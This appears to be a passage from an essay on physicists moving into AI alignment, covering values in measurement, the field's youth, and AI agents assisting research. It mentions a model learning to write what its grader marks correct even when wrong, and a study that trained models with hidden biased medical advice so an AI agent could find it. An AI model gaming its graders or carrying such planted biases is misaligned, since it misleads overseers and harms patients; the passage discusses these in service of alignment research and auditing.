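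Alignment also involves values. Physicists can measure a share price without agreeing on what it should be, but to measure whether a model acted as intended, they have to decide whose intentions count and who judges. Anthropic compares a model trained on flawed judgements to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher. The student may learn to write what the teacher will mark as correct, even when it is wrong. More precise statistics won't help if the judgements are wrong.

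Alignment is also a young field. Physicists have less to learn before they can contribute than they did in biology, so the penalty for changing fields may be smaller. But they also have fewer established results to check their ideas against. Researchers still disagree about what the hard problems are, so the field's adoption of a theory is even weaker evidence that the theory is true than it was in the earlier cases.

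AI systems now do part of the research. Wang and colleagues trained models to give biased medical answers, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and then had an AI agent investigate the models to find the bias. This help makes tests like the one above easier to run. It also weakens Wentworth's case for recruiting people who know a lot of applied mathematics, because a model can now supply much of it on request. The three also used a language model as a judge in several of their measurements. Such a judge may miss the same errors as the models it grades, so people should check a sample of its verdicts.
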